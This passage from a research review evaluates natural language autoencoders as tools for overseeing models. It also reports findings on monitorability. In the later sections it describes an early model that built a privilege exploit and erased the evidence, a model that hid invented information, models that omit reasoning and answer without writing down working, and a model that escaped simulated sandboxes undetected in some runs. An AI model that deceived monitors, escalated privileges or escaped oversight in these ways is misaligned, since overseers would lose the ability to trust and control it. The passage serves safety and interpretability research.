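Any score that depends only on the reconstructions, such as the FVE, is the same for both NLAs. But a person reading the new one sees σ(z) and takes it at face value. If the rule swaps the claims in a true account with those in a false one, the reader will prefer the false account. Even a perfect FVE of 1 can't rule this out. Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem for disentanglement uses a similar argument, in which the decoder undoes a remixing of the factors.

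The theorem is about the score and doesn't predict what training will produce. Anthropic's KL penalty discourages such swaps, because the warm-started verbalizer would rarely write about a wedding when the text was about a court case. But this protection depends on the warm start, so it wouldn't help an NLA that started from false examples. Denamganaï accepts that reconstruction and legibility could still be correlated among the NLAs people actually train.

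### What the transcript already settles

Denamganaï also proved a limit on what explanations can add for an overseer who has the transcript. Suppose the answer to a question, Y, depends only on the conversation so far, such as whether the user asked about trademarks. The model computes its activation from the conversation and its fixed weights, and the verbalizer sees only the activation. Each step can lose information about Y but can't create any, so

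I(Y; explanation) ≤ I(Y; activation) ≤ I(Y; transcript)

where I is mutual information. The transcript settles Y completely, so the explanation has nothing to add.

Explanations could add information about facts that also depend on the weights, such as an unstated plan or a habit acquired in fine-tuning. Denamganaï cites work by Karvonen and colleagues on activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These oracles recovered secrets that fine-tuning had put into a model, even though the conversations never mentioned them. But outside such experiments, researchers rarely know the right answers to questions about such facts.

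The limit is on how much information a text contains, not on how easy it is to use. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess an author's age, native language or historical period. With almost all of the 32 wordings of each question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the author's text. The explanations seem to state things the model had picked up but couldn't or wouldn't report. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, was much more accurate from the text alone. Explanations may therefore add little on questions like these when an overseer can have a stronger model read the transcript.

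### Line-ups of true and false accounts

Denamganaï used 96 real chatbot conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, the model's released NLA generated one explanation from the activation two tokens before the end.

A language model read each transcript and wrote short, true accounts of four aspects of it, such as its topic or what the user had asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account, changing one or two claims in each. For example, an adventure about shifting reality became one about time travel. Denamganaï kept a false version only if its new words did not appear in the conversation and a judge given the transcript preferred the true account regardless of which came first.

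Various monitors then ranked the accounts using different evidence. A monitor's score is the share of rivals it ranks below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5. Because a line-up can contain clues of its own, Denamganaï also ran each monitor with evidence from the wrong conversation and used that result as a floor:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

A language model acting as a judge scored 0.615 with the right explanation and 0.563 with the wrong one. The gain of 0.052 is about 12% of the 0.437 between the lower score and 1.

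In an easier version, the competing accounts were true accounts of other conversations, so a monitor only had to identify the conversation. The table shows the results for Qwen. The reconstructor served as a monitor by turning each account into an activation and measuring how close that activation was to the evidence.

| Monitor | Evidence | Identifying the conversation (score) | Rejecting close rivals (gain) | Rejecting close rivals, true account paraphrased (gain) |
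|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Transcript | 0.97 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Judge | Explanation | 0.86 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Reconstructor | Explanation | 0.79 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Reconstructor | Activation | 0.80 | 17.7% | 2.4% |
| Linear probe | Activation | 0.86 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The monitors in the last four rows were fairly good at identifying the conversation, with gains of 58 to 74%, but much worse at rejecting false accounts that were close to the true one. The reconstructor and the probe seemed to do slightly better than the judge given the explanation, but their gains became indistinguishable from zero when Denamganaï paraphrased the true account, because they had been responding more to its wording than to its claims. The judge kept its small gain after paraphrasing. It gained about 25% with Gemma's explanations, far less than with a transcript.

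A private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor could have caused this failure, since an outsider would then misread the explanations. Denamganaï checked by having Gemma's reconstructor read Qwen's explanations. It rejected close rivals about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did, so a private code doesn't explain the result for Qwen. In the reverse test, Gemma's own reconstructor did 12 percentage points better than Qwen's on the original wording, which suggests that some private conventions had developed. But Qwen's did better on the paraphrased accounts, and Denamganaï couldn't explain why.

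Other ways of turning activations into text did no better. The judge gained 19% with descriptions from an activation oracle for Gemma, and at most 7% with the logit lens, which lists the words the model would most likely output if it stopped at the activation's layer. The oracle received only a general request to describe the text, and it might do better with the specific questions its developers trained it to answer.

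The line-ups are a demanding test for an NLA because the rivals differ from the true account in details, which NLAs often get wrong, and the monitors saw only one explanation per conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across several positions, which this experiment didn't try. The selection of rivals also favored the transcript, because a judge with the transcript had helped choose them. Still, a small model that only checks whether one text implies another gained 63% from the transcript and an insignificant 7% from the explanations, so most of the details needed to reject the rivals were missing from the explanations or hard to find in them.

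### Whether a hint caused the answer

The line-ups cover only facts that a reader could check in the transcript. To test something a reader couldn't check there, Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with hints and asked whether the hint had caused the answer. The models replied with a single letter and no written reasoning.

Suppose a model answers B when there is no hint. If it switches to D when given a note saying that a professor favours D, the hint caused the answer. If the note favours B and the model still answers B, the hint probably didn't cause the answer. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the matching letter, so only the run without a hint distinguishes the two cases, and the monitors didn't see that run.

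A monitor that knew the correct answers could use them to guess whether a hint had changed the model's answer. Hints that changed an answer usually pointed to wrong options, while the answers the model reached on its own were usually right. A monitor that attributed the answer to the hint whenever the hinted option was wrong would score 0.82 on one of the two question sets without any information about the model. Denamganaï therefore also scored the monitors on subsets in which every hint was wrong.

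A linear probe trained on the activations scored 0.73 and 0.72 on the two question sets for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. On a subset of Qwen's questions where knowing the correct answers gave no advantage, it scored 0.84. The activation just before the answer therefore contained information about the hint's effect.

None of the explanations of those activations, 465 for Qwen and 630 for Gemma, mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that the model was about to answer. No monitor reading them gained more than 8%, even though an NLA could have given an overseer information here that the transcript didn't contain.

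The result comes from one position in each prompt, and the explanation of an earlier activation might have mentioned the hint. Denamganaï chose this position because the probe worked best there on Qwen. That choice ensured that the information was present, but not that the verbalizer was likely to report it.

### When further training makes explanations less useful

Bazzani and Mossing tracked how useful explanations became during training. They trained four versions of an NLA on Qwen3-8B, each from three random seeds, for 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. All their evaluation scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds and then diverged, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

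| What the explanations should reveal | Score after the first 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Flat |
| The age of a blog's author | Flat |
| The period in which a book was written | Fell |
| A technique for a maths problem solved without written working | Fell |
| A secret word the model was trained to hide | Kept rising for most of training |
| A concept the researchers had added to the activations | Kept rising for most of training |

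Someone who kept the version with the best reconstructions could therefore end up with one that reveals less about the model's unwritten reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why useful information might not appear in the text.

- **The activation doesn't contain it.** This could explain the flat scores for hints and authors' ages. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and other methods of reading activations were no better than the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.
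- **The activation contains it, but training doesn't reward the verbalizer for reporting it.** Information that helps less with reconstruction may lose its place to information that helps more. This would explain why the scores for historical periods and maths fell.
- **Training rewards it, but the verbalizer hasn't learned to report it yet.** The scores for secret words and added concepts were still rising, so more training or better optimisation might help.

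Denamganaï's probe found the information in the activations, so missing information can't explain every failure with hints. It could still explain the failures in Qwen3-8B, because the two studies used different models and hints. The lack of a reward resembles a problem with the beta-VAE, where training on pixel error made the model encode position before rotation, regardless of what an observer wanted to know.

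Changing the NLA's input helped with some questions. A version that received activations from 28 layers was better at revealing added concepts and some secret words. Giving the NLA a summary of activations from earlier positions improved its guesses about historical periods. Neither change improved the scores for hints or authors' ages.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce the work of auditing long transcripts by averaging activations over a window of many tokens and explaining the average. In one test, Qwen had invented information because a tool was broken, and had not admitted doing so. Averaging made the explanations more likely to reveal this, until the window became longer than the invented passage. But averaging made secret words harder to find, because they appeared mostly in explanations of tokens at the start of the model's reply. The best window length therefore depends on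 how long the relevant information lasts, which an overseer may not know in advance.

Bazzani and Mossing rewarded the NLA for accurate claims in a short final phase of training, which made it less sensitive to added concepts but didn't noticeably harm its other scores. Using the reward throughout training can make explanations less specific. For a text about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the standard NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA trained with the reward from the start described an academic event about Korean language or culture, probably at a university. That description is correct but would also fit many other texts, so it gives an overseer less help in choosing between similar accounts. Denamganaï suggests rewarding explanations directly for separating true accounts from false rivals, but nobody has tested this yet.

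### Identifying a state without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a description picks out the right activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. In their hypothetical example, the first part of an explanation is that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news.

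The first part may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the second part won't affect the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, will affect the score only as far as the new words change the reconstruction. The part an overseer cares about most could therefore be false without lowering the score.

Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and an internal feature for Texas seemed to be involved. When researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had not been involved, the answer would probably not have changed in this way, so the experiment could have refuted the explanation.

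They find some support for their view in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results. Deleting a false claim from an explanation hurt the reconstruction more if the claim was related to the text than if it was unrelated, as expected if words can raise the score just by being close to the right topic. But all the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing with it.

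One reply is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never relied on reconstruction alone, but also checked their audit findings against training data, attribution graphs and the effects of steering. These checks would have been valid wherever the ideas came from, so an NLA only has to produce ideas worth checking.

Šekrst and Geld accept this but argue that independent checks are least available for the behaviours that worry overseers most, such as deception and hidden goals. According to Bazzani and Mossing, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview created an exploit to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence. The NLA's explanations described this as an attempt to avoid detection. The model's actions showed the removal, but the motive was harder to verify. Šekrst and Geld similarly doubt the checks on whether Claude recognised tests, because the model might only have been responding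 to artificial-looking prompts.

Their argument seems too pessimistic about hidden goals, though. A proposed goal often implies other behaviour that an auditor can look for. For example, if an explanation suggests that a model exploits flaws in reward models, the auditor can test whether the model also exploits flaws that haven't yet come up. This could show that the explanation was wrong, though it wouldn't prove that the explanation described the motive correctly.

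Šekrst and Geld propose that NLA reports separate claims that identify a state from claims about its purpose, and label claims about purpose as hypotheses until someone tests them. They also want reports to include the error rate for checkable claims as a warning about the rest. To test a claim about purpose, they suggest editing it and steering the model with the result, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the rabbit rhyme. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim. If the reconstruction does change, the model's response gives some evidence about what the state does. This evidence can be ambiguous because steering may just add the edited text's content to the model's activations, much as a new instruction in the prompt would.

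### Models that write down less of their reasoning

The usual alternative to reading activations is to have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

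One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. For earlier models, the figure was at most about 6 minutes. In tests, AISI found that recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

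In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor caught almost all escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

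In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects the problem to grow as models become more intelligent. It found that base models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. It describes both abilities as imperfect indicators of how hard a model is to monitor.

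If models write down less of their reasoning, overseers will have to get more of their evidence from activations. Of the evaluations described here, Bazzani and Mossing's maths test comes closest to this situation, because Qwen had to answer immediately and the explanation was supposed to mention how Qwen had solved the problem. The score fell as training continued. Even a high score would have been limited evidence, because the judge checked only whether the technique in the explanation was a plausible way to get the answer, not whether Qwen had used it.
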